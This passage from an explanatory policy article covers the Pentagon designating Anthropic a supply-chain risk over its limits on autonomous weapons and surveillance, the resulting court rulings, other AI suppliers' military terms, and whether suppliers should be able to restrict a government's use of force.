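The Pentagon refused, saying that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. According to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a Centre for European Policy paper by Küsters and Conradie (2026), officials also described Claude's safeguards as "woke AI". On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

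Congress wrote the laws behind such designations mainly to keep out suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The laws let the Pentagon exclude a company from Pentagon contracts and from the work that other contractors do for the Pentagon. The government designated Anthropic under two of these laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). The Next Web reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the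 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). As of mid-November, the appeals ruling stood.

The rulings conflict more in effect than in reasoning, because the courts applied different laws. A government can have a real security concern and also want to punish a critic. But the security argument applies to every company that updates a model, including those the Pentagon prefers, because each can influence its model. Anthropic stands out because it had announced limits it wanted to keep, although it told the California court that it couldn't alter or switch off Claude during military operations.

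A Senate draft addresses both of Anthropic's concerns. It would prohibit lethal force without appropriate human judgement and would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

### What other suppliers have published

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published extracts from it. The military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The protection therefore depends on what Pentagon policy requires, and the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later,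 weaker directive wouldn't weaken this protection. The company also planned to run its models only in the cloud, which is a practical barrier to using them in drones because a drone would lose access to the model if it lost its radio link.

In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. In its current principles, Google calls for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but names no military use that it would refuse.

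Palantir chooses its customers but doesn't restrict what they do, so an army that uses its software makes its own decisions about targets. In its filing to go public in 2020, Palantir told investors that it wouldn't work with the Chinese Communist Party. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote in the same filing that its software helped to target terrorists, and that Silicon Valley's engineers knew no more than other people about what justice requires.

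Of the four companies, only Anthropic sought a weapons limit that didn't depend on the Pentagon's own rules. That limit covered only the release of force, so an officer could have asked Claude to rank a thousand targets and then approved them all in an hour without breaching the company's terms on autonomous weapons.

### Should a supplier be able to limit a government's use of force?

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused, saying he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Musk held no elected office in Ukraine, but his decision affected which ships its navy could attack.

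The Pentagon is concerned about AI suppliers setting their own conditions on military use. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can question it, but a company answers mainly to its owners. If five suppliers each set different conditions, officers would have to remember which program they could use for which target. A supplier might also change its conditions during a battle, when the armed forces can't switch to another.

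However, nobody has a general duty to sell weapons, and a company that can't refuse a use isn't really agreeing to a contract. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its software fails. Customers don't usually treat a crane maker's ten-tonne safety limit as interference in management. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, while his objection to surveillance was about what a government should do even if the software worked.

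Much of the disagreement disappears if a supplier has to state its limits before the sale and can't enforce them by switching the software off during an operation. The government can then accept the limits or buy elsewhere. SpaceX's refusal was troubling because Ukraine had come to depend on the service and had no alternative. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon was entitled to end its contract with Anthropic, but it didn't need to label the company a security risk as well.

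Küsters and Conradie reject the assumption that ethical limits must make an army less effective, but they concede that Western limits would put the West at a disadvantage unless rivals accepted verifiable limits too. This objection applies more strongly to a ban on autonomous weapons than to expiry dates or a no-strike check, because those safeguards also help an army avoid wasting missiles on schools.

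Supplier terms are a weak safeguard. The Pentagon found another company the same day. Küsters and Conradie write that Russia's military relies on open-weight civilian models from other countries, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. The developer can't see or stop what such a user does with the model. A legislature's rules at least apply to every program its own armed forces use, whoever made it.
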